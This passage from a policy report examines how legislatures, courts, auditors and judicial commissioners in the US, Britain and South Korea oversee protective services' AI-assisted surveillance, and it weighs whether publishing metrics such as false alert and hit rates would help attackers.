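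Members of the minority party can rarely force officials to answer, but they can ask GAO for a study. Two Democrats in a Republican House requested the 2026 report on incidents. A study takes much longer than a subpoena, but GAO's staff can gather evidence that a minority member couldn't get alone.

### Courts

A court can order an agency to stop only if somebody brings a case. A pedestrian whose face Helix compares with its gallery gets no notice and may never learn of the comparison. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their own communications.

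People find it easier to sue once surveillance has had visible consequences, because someone whom an agency has identified, but whose information it has merely kept, has much less to show a judge. *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (Fischler, 2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs say that Homeland Security used technology to identify them and then retaliated, among other things by revoking their membership of programmes that speed travellers through airport security and border checks. These are allegations, and they concern immigration enforcement.

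The law also gives little protection in public places. The Supreme Court has held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, so the police can generally follow them without a warrant. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required a warrant for extensive records of where a phone had been. The Secret Service's number-plate searches could fall under either rule, depending on how much they reveal. Helix covers a limited area, so its record of a car's movements is probably far less extensive than a phone company's record of a phone's. A nationwide plate database is more like the phone records, and the Secret Service told GAO that it had agreements to search number-plate data collected by others.

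A pending lawsuit could matter for Sentry. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has sued Homeland Security over a withdrawn policy that limited the personal data the department's mobile apps could collect. The group says the department has labelled the policy "archived content" since February 2025. The policy covered apps developed by the department or in coordination with it, which may well include Sentry.

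### Britain's judges and inspectors

In Britain, a judge must approve some kinds of surveillance before they begin. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who issues a warrant to intercept someone's calls needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. In urgent cases the interception can start immediately, but the commissioner must decide within three working days, and a refusal cancels the warrant. An older law requires a commissioner's approval before police hide a microphone or camera in a home or private car, except in urgent cases.

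The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies' records afterwards. If it finds a serious error and disclosure is in the public interest, it must tell the person affected. People who suspect surveillance but can't prove it can complain to a special tribunal, which can examine secret evidence without showing it to them. This avoids part of the American problem, since the tribunal can find out what happened without relying on the complainant to prove it.

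These laws apply to methods of surveillance, whether or not they use AI. If police guarding the prime minister want to intercept a suspect's messages, the warrant needs approval whether an officer or a language model will read them. But a live face recognition camera that police use openly in the street is not covert surveillance, so no commissioner approves its watch list. Secretly following a suspect in public needs only a senior police officer's authorisation. A British version of Helix, with signs telling people about the cameras, would therefore mostly operate without a judge's prior approval. Courts could still review it later, as the High Court did with live facial recognition in London.

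### South Korea's National Assembly

South Korea's National Assembly approves the budget of the Presidential Security Service and can summon its officials. Under the law on parliamentary testimony, they can't refuse to answer just because the information is secret. The law makes an exception for secrets about the military, diplomacy or North Korea whose disclosure would clearly endanger the state. The head of a body that belongs to the president's office invokes the exception for that body, so the security chief can claim it for his own service. The Assembly can reject the claim and demand a statement from the prime minister.

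After the standoff in January 2025, opposition lawmakers proposed abolishing the service and giving its work to the police, but the service still exists. An Assembly committee investigated the martial law, but Yoon ignored its summons. Choi, as acting president, vetoed two bills to create a special prosecutor. The Assembly was able to create one only in June 2025, after voters had elected a new president. The prosecutor charged Yoon the next month with obstructing his own arrest.

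None of these powers is specific to AI. Lawmakers can ask about the service's closed chatbot as they can about any purchase, but no public rule seems to require the service to tell them before it starts using such a system. The state auditor can't fully make up for this because the constitution places it under the president, unlike the GAO, which works for Congress.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

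A protective service has good reason to hide its cameras' blind spots, but some facts about a system are less useful to an attacker.

A service could publish its false alert rate, the number of searches, the time limit for keeping video and the results of audits into misuse, and give the hit rate only to cleared reviewers. The hit rate is the share of people on the watch list whom the cameras recognise. If a listed man had assumed it was 95% and learned it was 60%, he would raise his estimate of his chance of walking past unnoticed from 5% to 40%, and might decide to come. He would learn much less about his own chances from the false alert rate, but the public would learn from it how often guards question innocent people. The other information would also be of little use to him. The service might have to round the false alert rate, because someone who knew which software it used could compare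 the exact figure with published tests and estimate the hit rate.

There is little evidence that oversight reports have helped attackers. The Butler gunman scouted the rally with his own drone, and the suspect at the Washington Hilton was a customer of the hotel. Neither is publicly known to have used an audit. London's police publish their false alerts and arrests, and they still catch wanted people. However, a patient assassin may study such reports more carefully than a burglar would, and attacks on leaders are too rare to settle the question.

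Secrecy can also leave faults uncorrected. If GAO had given its findings about overdue policies only to the Secret Service, the agency would have had less reason to promise new policies.

There are several ways to share information without publishing everything:

| Method | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Purposes, data collected, false alert rates, numbers of searches | The service writes it and can leave things out |
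| Cleared reviewers | Logs, hit rates, blind spots | The department can delay their access, and they can't tell the public what they find |
| Delayed publication | Faults that the service has since fixed | People affected learn late, and the delay can grow |
| Closed hearing | Questions about current methods | Legislators may lack the technical knowledge to challenge the answers |

Oversight also depends on how many reviewers are cleared. According to Raw Story's *Kristi Noem accused of lying to Congress about ‘top secret’ airport security*, which relays a Daily Beast story, the department classified a key finding about airport security so tightly that only 13 people in the government could read it, including three members of Congress. Such a restriction would keep a finding from attackers, but also from nearly every legislator who could vote to fix the problem.

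In a workable arrangement, the service would publish its false alert rates and number of searches every year, while auditors with security clearance tested the hit rate and examined the logs. The auditors would report to a closed hearing where the service had to answer them. Their report would become public once the service had fixed the faults, or after two years if it hadn't. To get a longer delay, the service would have to persuade someone outside the department.

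### When the overseers have bodyguards

The Secret Service protects some of the people who oversee it. GAO lists the secretary of homeland security, who can stop an audit on protective grounds, among the Secret Service's protectees. Most members of Congress don't have this conflict of interest, because they are protected by the Capitol Police, who answer to Congress. The US Marshals Service protects federal judges, so a judge could be in an awkward position if a case concerned the marshals' own cameras.

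Protected officials have more to fear from a missed attacker than from false alerts, and they may hesitate to criticise guards who know whom they meet and where they sleep. Even overseers without bodyguards have some reason for that worry, as the searches of Jason Chaffetz's file showed.

Protectees could still take part in decisions about accuracy and equipment, while people the Secret Service does not guard decide whom it may watch and how long it may keep the records. If the secretary wanted to stop an audit of the service, a small bipartisan committee of legislators could be required to confirm the decision within a few days. Britain has a similar conflict of interest. The prime minister, whose bodyguards belong to one of the police forces that the commissioners inspect, receives the commissioners' annual report and can remove parts of it before publication on grounds such as national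 security.
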